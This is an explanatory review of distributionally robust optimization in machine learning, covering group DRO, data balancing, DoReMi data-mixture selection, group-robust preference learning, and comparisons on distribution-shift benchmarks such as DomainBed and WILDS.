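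For the delivery firm under log loss, a slack of k standard errors therefore multiplies the expected regret by about 1 + k² in large samples, so a slack of one standard error roughly doubles it. If the true probability is 0.7, the firm's original slack of 0.1 with 100 records is about 2.2 standard errors, which makes its expected regret nearly six times that of ERM.

The theorem also covers ordinary regularization and, for convex losses, Wasserstein balls. A suitable ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights, is known to always lower expected squared error in linear regression. Lam reconciles this with the theorem by explaining that the gain is of order 1/n², while the regret itself is of order 1/n. For example, if the true average is 1 and the observations have a standard deviation of 1, the best amount of shrinkage lowers the expected squared error of the estimated average by 17% with five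 observations, but by only 0.1% with 1,000.

The theorem therefore leaves room for pessimism to help when samples are small. The lasso and the matching Wasserstein methods can also do better than ERM in high-dimensional problems where only a few features matter. Pessimism can also help when the loss has corners, as in Duchi and Namkoong's contrived example, where the variance penalty improved the rate from 1/√n to nearly 1/n. The theorem doesn't cover their simulation either, because Lam's formula for divergence balls divides by the standard deviation of the loss at the best parameters, which was zero there.

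DRO can still give a bound on future loss despite Lam's theorem, as it did in the experiments of Villuendas and colleagues. But a loss can stay below a bound simply because the bound is high.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Lam discusses work by Gotoh, Kim and Lim, who show that a small amount of pessimism λ raises the average loss in proportion to λ² but lowers the variance of the loss from case to case in proportion to λ. For small λ this looks like a good trade. Lam replies that this variation mostly averages out over many future cases, and that a user who dislikes it should build that dislike into the loss function. The wish to avoid a disaster is common enough in medicine or finance that neither measure will suit everyone.

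### Networks that fit every example

Large networks can often fit all their training labels exactly. Once the loss on every training example is zero, the average loss is zero under any reweighting, so the adversary cannot raise it. Many different networks fit the data equally well, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under broad conditions, the weights don't influence which one training reaches. Their results cover fixed weights, as in importance weighting, and weights that change at every step, as in most versions of DRO.

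The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more features than examples. Each gradient step is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its example weight and current error. So the parameters move only along linear combinations of the training inputs, however the weights change. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one point reachable in this way fits every example.

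For instance, suppose the two training inputs are (1, 0, 1) with outcome 3 and (0, 1, 1) with outcome 0, and all parameters start at zero. Training can only reach parameters of the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1), and only a = 2 and b = −1 fit both outcomes, which gives the parameters (2, −1, 1). Giving the second example a hundred times as much weight changes the path and speed of training but not the end point.

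Very wide networks behave almost like linear models whose features stay fixed from the start of training. Zhai and colleagues prove that with squared loss, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network approach each other as the width grows, provided the example weights settle at positive values. With log loss, a linear classifier's parameters grow without limit, but their direction settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, again whatever the weights. (CVaR can give some examples a weight of zero, so these two results may not cover it. The linear result for squared loss does, as long as the training error goes to zero.)

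Regularization can break the equivalence, but only if it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the data. If a wide network with a penalty still gets its average squared loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most an amount of order √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model and six MNIST digits, five zeros and a one. With no penalty or a penalty of 0.1, ERM, importance weighting and a group-based form of DRO all reached the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, the three methods reached different parameters, and none fitted the data completely.

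Early stopping can work for a related reason. The weights on the examples affect the path training takes, so a network stopped partway may differ from the one ERM would have produced. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite benchmark studies in which it brought no significant gain on realistic ones. Their theorems also have limited bearing on networks of ordinary width, whose features change during training.

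A learner can make the weights affect the final boundary by changing the loss. Some losses require wider margins for rare classes, and others fall towards zero slowly enough that the weights still matter at the end of training. Collecting more data or starting from a pre-trained network also changes the final boundary, but neither involves an adversary. The theorem also doesn't apply to a Wasserstein adversary, because moving an example can raise a loss that reweighting would leave at zero.

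### Outliers and wrong labels

A network that doesn't fit every training example still has some large losses for the adversary to weight, and some of these will come from wrong labels. Of the ten losses in the last section (eight of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 2.0), the adversaries gave the largest between 22% and 100% of the weight. If that example were mislabelled, the learner could end up training only on a single wrong label.

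Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters in *DORO*, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small network on 5,049 examples and measured its average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. The two DRO methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimizer didn't cause these problems.

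They then trained with ERM, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had deleted 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels of these examples, DRO became inaccurate and unstable again, while ERM got only slightly worse. Flipping the labels gives better evidence than deleting examples, because the deleted examples may have included correct but difficult ones.

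Their method, DORO, adds an optimistic step. In each training batch, it ignores the largest fraction ε of the losses and applies DRO to the rest. For the ten losses with ε = 10%, it drops the loss of 2.0, and the CVaR of the worst 20% falls from 1.50 to 0.60. Zhai and colleagues report better accuracy and stability than DRO on COMPAS and on two larger datasets, one of faces and one of online comments. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar optimistic layer to a smoother, Bayesian form of DRO.

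The user has to choose ε, which should be at least the true share of bad examples. But a high loss can come from either a wrong label or a correct example of a rare kind, and the user can't tell which from the loss alone. If the model does badly on a small group that makes up 1% of the data, setting ε to 2% could remove the people DRO was supposed to protect.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, separate corruption, which happens before training, from distribution shift, which happens after it. They aim for a low worst-case loss around the clean distribution, even though an adversary may have replaced a fraction ε of the sample with arbitrary points. They use a Wasserstein ball because f-divergence balls can amplify outliers, and they work with a linear model and a convex loss with limited slope. Their algorithm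 minimizes the resulting penalized loss using estimates of averages that a few extreme points can't distort.

If a fraction ε of the data is corrupted, the error in the resulting worst-case loss is at most of order √ε times the product of the size of the best weights, the spread of the data and the steepest slope of the loss. Cutting the corruption from 4% to 1% therefore halves this bound. With d features, the guarantee requires a sample of at least order d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. It doesn't extend to deep networks.

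Regression has a much older optimistic method. In Okuno's description, the learner may correct each outcome, at a price, before measuring the error. For a prediction error of r and a price of 2 per unit of correction, the loss is

minimum over m of (r + m)² + 2|m|.

An error of 1 still has a loss of 1. An error of 10 has a loss of 19 instead of 100, because the learner corrects the outcome by 9. Apart from a constant factor, this is Huber's loss from 1964. It grows linearly for large errors, so one bad record has limited influence. Okuno contrasts this optimism about outcomes with pessimism about inputs, which acts as a penalty on the weights. Optimism reduces the bias caused by outliers, while pessimism reduces the variance of the estimate.

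### Sets that are too large

The other common failure, which can happen even with clean data, is an uncertainty set so large that the predictor ignores the data, as the delivery firm's forecast did with a slack of 0.2. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) expect this to become more common, because machine learning models are often accurate in practice while their provable error limits are enormous. An uncertainty set based on the provable limit would be so large that its guarantee, though true, would be useless.

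One example is choosing a location for a service hub when a customer's dissatisfaction is the squared distance to it. The customers' average position minimises average dissatisfaction. If the set of distributions considered includes every distribution over the region, the pessimistic choice is the centre of the region, wherever the recorded customers live.

Minimax regret, Savage's alternative, is less prone to such extremes. If the firm's interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the forecast with the lowest worst-case regret is 0.715, so the firm still uses its records. But this forecast has a higher worst-case loss than ERM's 0.7, because it is further from the dangerous end of the interval, which lowers its regret at the favourable end. Kurtz and van Parys show that the same can happen with the hub. In their example, the minimax-regret location had higher costs than the ordinary one both on the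 predicted distribution and in the worst case at every set size. Minimax regret can also be intractable even when the original problem is a simple linear program.

They propose instead judging each decision by its adversarial regret. For a given set size, this is the decision's worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any decision could achieve at that size. Their method controls this regret for all set sizes at once, so the user doesn't have to know how wrong the prediction might be. For the delivery firm, minimizing the largest adversarial regret over every slack from 0 to 0.2 gives a forecast of 0.601.

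| Forecast | Chosen by | Worst loss, interval 0.5 to 0.9 | Worst regret, same interval | Largest adversarial regret, slack 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minimax loss, slack 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.119 |
| 0.601 | Regret across set sizes | 1.030 | 0.324 | 0.030 |
| 0.7 | ERM | 1.126 | 0.168 | 0.126 |
| 0.715 | Minimax regret, slack 0.2 | 1.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |

The forecast of 0.601 has a worst-case loss within 0.030 bits of the best possible, whichever slack is right. Kurtz and van Parys also found a better trade-off between average and worst-case performance in their experiments. But the comparison is with a pessimist who knows the right set size. If deliveries are punctual 90% of the time, the firm's regret is 0.324 bits, compared with 0.168 for ERM. The method also requires a range of set sizes to cover, and it can be solved exactly only for certain simple cost functions and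 sets. Approximation algorithms are available for the rest.

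## Does training for the worst-off group protect it?

A user who knows which groups the data contain can limit the adversary to changing how common each group is, without singling out examples inside a group. This limit can change which classifier is best, as it did for the classifiers with 5% and 8% errors in the last section.

### How an accurate classifier fails a minority

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images but wrong on every landbird on water and every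 waterbird on land. Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation. Because average accuracy hides the problem, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst.

Two other datasets have the same structure. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, but only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs combine such a word with a second sentence that follows from the first.

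### The training loop

Group DRO lets the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. The expected loss is linear in the groups' shares, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, and the learner has to

minimize over θ the maximum over groups g of E_g[loss(θ)].

Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight, starting with equal weights, and repeat three steps.

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
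2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss multiplied by its group's weight.

If two groups have constant losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and η is 0.1, ten updates from each group raise the second group's weight from 0.50 to 0.71. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which made training unstable. Changing the weights gradually takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It requires a group label for every training example, but no group labels when the model is in use.

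For a convex loss, some fixed set of group weights would give the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the game first. For a neural network, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a worst loss of 1.0.

### The original experiments

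Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks, ResNet50 for the images and BERT for the text, with ERM or group DRO. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
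| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on weights | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods fitted nearly every training example, so the adversary had almost no loss left to reweight. Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI, though it did gain 17 points on Waterbirds. The large gains came when a penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, or a very short training run, stopped the network from fitting everything. (On MultiNLI only early stopping helped.)

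Comparing the two methods under the same regularization overstates group DRO's advantage, because the regularization made ERM much worse for the smallest groups. A fairer test is to tune each method separately for worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues did this and added a simple third method that samples every group equally often.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
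|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, though its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. But on the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of this gain in worst-group accuracy without an adversary. The adversary made a large difference only on MultiNLI.

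Some of group DRO's lead on the images may also come from a correction for group size. Small groups overfit more, so Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tune. With a strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Training for the worst-off group can help even when the groups aren't exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant traits to make 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

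### Balancing the groups instead

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested how much of this a user could get by balancing the data. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, with five runs each. They added CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic online comments and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. The last column shows what happens to the average when models are chosen by overall accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

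| Method | Group labels on training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, chosen by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
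| Discarding data until groups are equal | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, and discarding data averages 82.2%, even though the second method throws away so much. On Waterbirds it keeps four groups of 56 images, less than 5% of the training set. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is different because its misleading cue appears in only about 7% of the pairs. Balancing would then discard a lot of useful data to fix a minor problem, while group DRO adds only as much weight as a group's loss requires.

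Discarding data also depends less on regularization. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, its average falls by 1.5 points, while group DRO's falls by 10.3 and equal sampling's by 12. This fits the earlier result that reweighting may not change the solution a large network reaches, since removing examples changes the data the network has to fit. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for SVMs, balancing lowers worst-group error when extreme feature values are fairly common.

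The last column is the most useful for deciding where to spend money on labels. Worst-group accuracy rises 22.6 points between ERM with no group labels (57.9%) and group DRO with group labels for both training and model selection (80.5%). About two thirds of that gain comes from using group labels to choose the model, and the rest from using them in training. ERM with a model chosen using group labels (73.5%) also does better than group DRO with a model chosen without them (65.6%).

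Tuning also explains why the gap between ERM and group DRO was so much smaller here. Sagawa and colleagues also chose their models by worst-group accuracy, but from a narrower range of settings. ERM scored 47.8% on CelebA in their tests and 79.7% in those of Idrissi and colleagues.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognize the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7% on these images, compared with 73.8% on the ordinary test images, and close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. A network trained with no mismatched images reached 94% on the grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4%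 on the ordinary test images.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore keeps all of the ERM-trained network except the final linear layer. It fits a new final layer by logistic regression on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes and requires group labels only for the validation data, which supply the balanced examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues compare the worst-group accuracy of a method with no adversary to that of group DRO. The method scored 92.9% on Waterbirds (group DRO scored 91.4%), 88.3% on CelebA (88.9%), 74.7% on MultiNLI (77.7%) and 70.1% on CivilComments (69.9%). It therefore matches group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI.

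The Waterbirds comparison is uneven, however, because retraining the last layer on validation data gives it minority examples that group DRO never trained on. The dataset's creators spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in the validation set, which they could do only because they made the images themselves. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training set, the 1,199 validation images include about 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set has. A user with a skewed validation set would have fewer.

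The features may also be worse in other applications. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but is still susceptible to spurious correlations.

### A broader comparison without group labels

Most users have no group labels. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. The main comparison used no group labels for training or model selection, so methods that need groups treated each class as a group.

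Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM and 64.5% for group DRO applied to classes. Sampling every class at the same rate scored 64.3%, so the adversary added only 0.2 points. More than half of group DRO's average gain over ERM came from one dataset of chest X-rays, CheXpert, where group DRO scored 74.7% and ERM scored 41.7%. The best methods were deep feature reweighting (66.2%) and another method that retrains the last layer (66.1%). CVaR, which needs no groups, scored 57.8%, below ERM.

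Existing methods helped when a cue was misleading or a class was rare, but brought little improvement when the only problem was a rare group. They brought none when the test data contained groups missing from the training data, because an adversary that can only mix known groups can't represent an unknown one.

Yang and colleagues also found a simple substitute for group labels when choosing a model: picking the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class. On six datasets, this averaged 1.8 points below the best possible choice, while picking by overall accuracy averaged 15.0 points below. The large losses that Idrissi and colleagues reported therefore seem to come mostly from using overall accuracy, not from lacking group labels. The substitute works less well when the worst group is only a small part of its class. On CelebA, where blond men are a small minority of blond people, it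 was 5.0 points below the best possible choice.

Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are right. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. A hospital using such a model might find more of the sick patients in a neglected group but raise more false alarms.

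### Topics as groups in language modelling

Language models learn from a mixture of sources, so each source or topic can serve as a group. The usual measure of loss is perplexity, 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits per word. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found that a model trained on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they added nine times as many news sentences to the training data, perplexity on new reviews rose to 43, even though the model had seen just as many reviews as before.

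They first tried CVaR on individual sentences, and the perplexity rose above 80. The worst sentences were often garbled, so the adversary made the model learn text nobody would want it to produce. They then used a program to sort the sentences into ten topics and let the adversary choose only among topics.

The loss itself was still a problem, because some topics are harder to predict than others. Suppose a model's loss is 6 bits per word on news, where the best possible is 5.9, and 5 bits on reviews, where the best possible is 4. The adversary chooses news because its loss is higher, even though the model has more room to improve on reviews. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the best possible loss on each topic, so that training minimizes something close to worst-case regret.

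With both changes, perplexity on reviews fell by 5.5 points, reversing about half of the increase caused by adding news to the training data. It also fell by 4 points on hotel reviews, which weren't in the training data. The method makes predictions worse if the user is too pessimistic. When the training data were all reviews, guarding against the worst 20% of topics raised perplexity by about 2 points.

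### Choosing a data mixture with DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used group DRO to decide how much of each source to include in the training data, and then discarded the robust model. The method first trains a small reference model on a default mixture. It then trains a second small model with group DRO to minimize the largest excess loss over the reference model on any source. The source weights, averaged over this second run, become the mixture for a much larger model, which is trained in the ordinary way.

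On The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, DoReMi used two small models of 280 million parameters to choose a new mixture. It raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture had lower perplexity on all 22 sources than one trained on the default mixture, even on the sources whose share DoReMi had cut. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher, and it matched the other model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the mixture took 8% as much computing as training the large model.

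The gain was smaller on GLaM, a dataset with eight sources. The first round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as equal shares, and a second round matched a mixture that GLaM's makers had tuned on the test tasks.

These results are stronger evidence for DoReMi's mixture than for training a model with group DRO. Xie and colleagues also compared models of equal size by their log loss on the worst source (in natural-log units; lower is better).

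| Parameters | Default mixture | Proxy trained with group DRO | Ordinary training on DoReMi's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

At 1 billion parameters, the proxy model, which was trained for its worst source, did worse than the default model on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the proxy is trained by reweighting the loss, while the main model is trained on more text from the favoured sources.

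### Whether the mixtures transfer

Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on DoReMi's published mixture for The Pile. Its perplexity was 0.7% worse than with the default mixture. The published mixture weights were calculated with a tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) that had a different vocabulary. With weights recalculated for their own tokenizer, perplexity was 2.6% better than with the default mixture.

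The recalculated mixture behaved as a pessimistic method should. Of the four mixtures they compared, it was worst on only two of the 22 sources and best on only three, while the default was worst on seven and best on seven. Their own method, which keeps adjusting the mixture during training to favour sources with high loss, lowered validation perplexity by a further 2.4%.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, tested DoReMi and other mixing methods on six combinations of sources with 160-million-parameter models. None consistently beat equal shares, which require no extra training runs. Their analysis suggests that DoReMi falls short partly because its update rule implicitly assumes that training on a source improves the model only on that source. The rule therefore ignores, for example, how training on books might improve the model's performance on web pages.

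The starting mixture also matters a lot. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares three versions of DoReMi, labelled OLMo, proportional and uniform, presumably after their reference mixtures. Even with the largest training budget, the uniform version had a higher loss on all five tests than either of the others had with a fiftieth of that budget, so DoReMi can evidently produce a bad mixture even though it is meant to protect against one.

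By 2026, researchers were using DoReMi mainly as a baseline for newer methods. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's search took over 87 times as much computing as the paper's own method, and that DoReMi's weights fluctuated during training. RegMix, another earlier method, was also more accurate than DoReMi in that comparison.

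### Groups of people with different preferences

Developers also train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, but when people disagree, a single reward model tends to follow the majority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead learns a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to do better for the group it serves worst.

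In one test with two groups, a single reward model was trained on twice as much data from the first group as from the second. The second group's win rate (the share of comparisons the model's answers won) was 48.9%. The MaxMin version raised it to 55.6%, and raised the first group's from 55.6% to 57.8%. But a single reward model trained on equal amounts of data from both groups gave the second group a win rate of 52.6%, so balancing the data alone achieved more than half of the second group's gain.

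*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) skips the reward model and applies group DRO directly to the loss on preferred and rejected answers. Since protecting the worst group can hurt the average, it also offers a compromise:

(1 − χ) · average loss over groups + χ · highest group loss,

where χ runs from 0 for ordinary training to 1 for group DRO.

This loss has the problem that Oren and colleagues corrected in language modelling. Suppose members of one group agree with each other on 90% of comparisons and members of another on only 60%. Even a model that predicted these percentages exactly would have a loss of 0.47 bits per comparison on the first group and 0.97 on the second. Group DRO would keep adding weight to the second group even after the model could no longer improve on it, and this would make the model worse for the first group.

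A low training loss for a group also doesn't show how good the model's answers are for its members. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore measures each group's welfare and compares it with a benchmark for that group, instead of limiting the highest loss across all groups.

Noisy losses remain a practical obstacle. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses DRO to set the mixture of subjects when one language model learns from several others. It combines DRO with older statistical methods that limit the influence of extreme values, so that outliers don't dominate the worst case. DORO ignored the highest losses for the same reason.

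## Do worst-case methods beat ordinary training on naturally shifted data?

Researchers created many of the shifts in the earlier experiments by pasting birds onto new backgrounds or drawing biased samples from UCI datasets, so they could match the shift to the method. Since 2020, several benchmarks have used natural shifts, such as photographs from new cameras, scans from new hospitals, and survey answers from other states or years. On most of these benchmarks, worst-case methods have done no better than carefully tuned ERM, and sometimes clearly worse.

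### What makes a comparison fair

Many of these benchmarks test domain generalization, in which a learner trains on examples from several sources, or domains, and then makes predictions in a domain it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that published results on this problem were hard to compare. Researchers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, and some didn't explain how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a benchmark that applies the same rules to every method.

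Each method gets the same tuning budget of 20 random combinations of settings for each test domain. Unequal budgets can make one method look better when it isn't. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their test accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher reports the best of 20 test scores for the new method and a single score for the old one, the new method will lead by about 1.9 points on average. Even with equal budgets, one method can get better settings by chance, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

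In a fair comparison, researchers also can't use the test domain to choose settings, because a user wouldn't have labelled data from it. They can instead hold out some examples from every training domain, or hold out each training domain in turn. To see how much this matters, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also chose settings with test-domain data, though they don't consider those results a valid benchmark. The table gives accuracy in the unseen domains.

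| Data used to choose settings | ERM, seven datasets | Group DRO, seven datasets | Best of the other methods | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same final layer works best in every training domain. Colored MNIST is a constructed dataset of digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. IRM beats ERM there by almost 12 points when its settings are chosen using test-domain data, but is slightly behind when they are chosen using held-out training examples.

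### Images and text from new places

Apart from two sets of altered digits, DomainBed's datasets contain real variety, including photographs, paintings, cartoons and animal pictures from different camera traps. None of the eight specialized methods beat ERM's average by more than one point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Group DRO's average was always lower than ERM's. Three quarters of its 1.5-point deficit in the first row comes from DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. DomainNet's domains range from photographs to quick doodles, so Group DRO may have given too much weight to doodles that no method could classify well.

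ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On Office-Home, it scored 67.5%, against 65.5% for the best earlier method. They attribute the gains to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and accept that some other methods might overtake ERM with the same improvements. Three years later, however, *ERM++* (2023) reported that further tuning had put ERM ahead of all recent leading methods on DomainBed.

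In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets from practical applications. They chose settings on a validation set that was also shifted from the training data. For the camera-trap photographs, this set came from cameras that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. Higher scores are better, and most are percentages of correct predictions.

| Dataset | Change in the test data | ERM, familiar data | ERM, test data | Group DRO, test data |
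|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, tumour images | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, cell images | New laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, molecules | New molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat, wheat photographs | New locations | 63.3 | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| CivilComments, online comments | Worst group only | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
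| FMoW, satellite images | New years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, satellite images (correlation) | New countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, product reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150, computer code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

(The familiar-data score for GlobalWheat comes from a slightly different test set.)

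Group DRO did worse than ERM on nine of the ten datasets. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, such as the two points on Camelyon17, where the standard deviation was six or seven points. The gaps on iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA are too large to be explained by that variation. IRM and CORAL, which makes feature statistics similar across domains, did little better. CORAL's gain of 1.8 points on iWildCam was the only improvement on ERM outside CivilComments.

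### Tables of survey, hospital and traffic records

Tabular data needs a separate comparison because tree ensembles such as XGBoost and LightGBM, rather than neural networks, are usually the best methods for it. These ensembles add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting hospital readmission and whether someone voted. They gave each method 100 tuning trials and used only data from the training domains to choose which model to keep.

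No method consistently beat the tree ensembles on the shifted data. The methods designed for robustness, including chi-square DRO, CVaR and group DRO, often had a smaller performance gap between familiar and shifted data, but they tended to do worse on the familiar data rather than better on the shifted data. A small gap alone doesn't show that a method predicts well, since random guessing would have no gap.

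The choice of tasks should, if anything, have favoured the robust methods, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which well-tuned standard methods had a significant performance gap between the original and shifted data. The choice of model put the robust methods at a disadvantage, however. All the DRO methods trained a plain neural network, so comparing them with XGBoost mixes the effect of pessimism with that of the model. Gardner and colleagues also tried robust losses with better networks and found no sign of a different result, but they describe this test as exploratory.

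Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, asked what kind of shift such tables contain. Their benchmark, WhyShift, gave each of 22 methods 200 combinations of settings for every pair of source and target. To explain each drop in accuracy, they used a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let R_src(x) and R_trg(x) be a predictor's expected loss on input x under the source and target label probabilities, and let S be a mix of inputs that are common in both places. The increase in loss is then

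(E_S[R_src] − E_src[R_src]) + (E_S[R_trg] − E_S[R_src]) + (E_trg[R_trg] − E_S[R_trg]).

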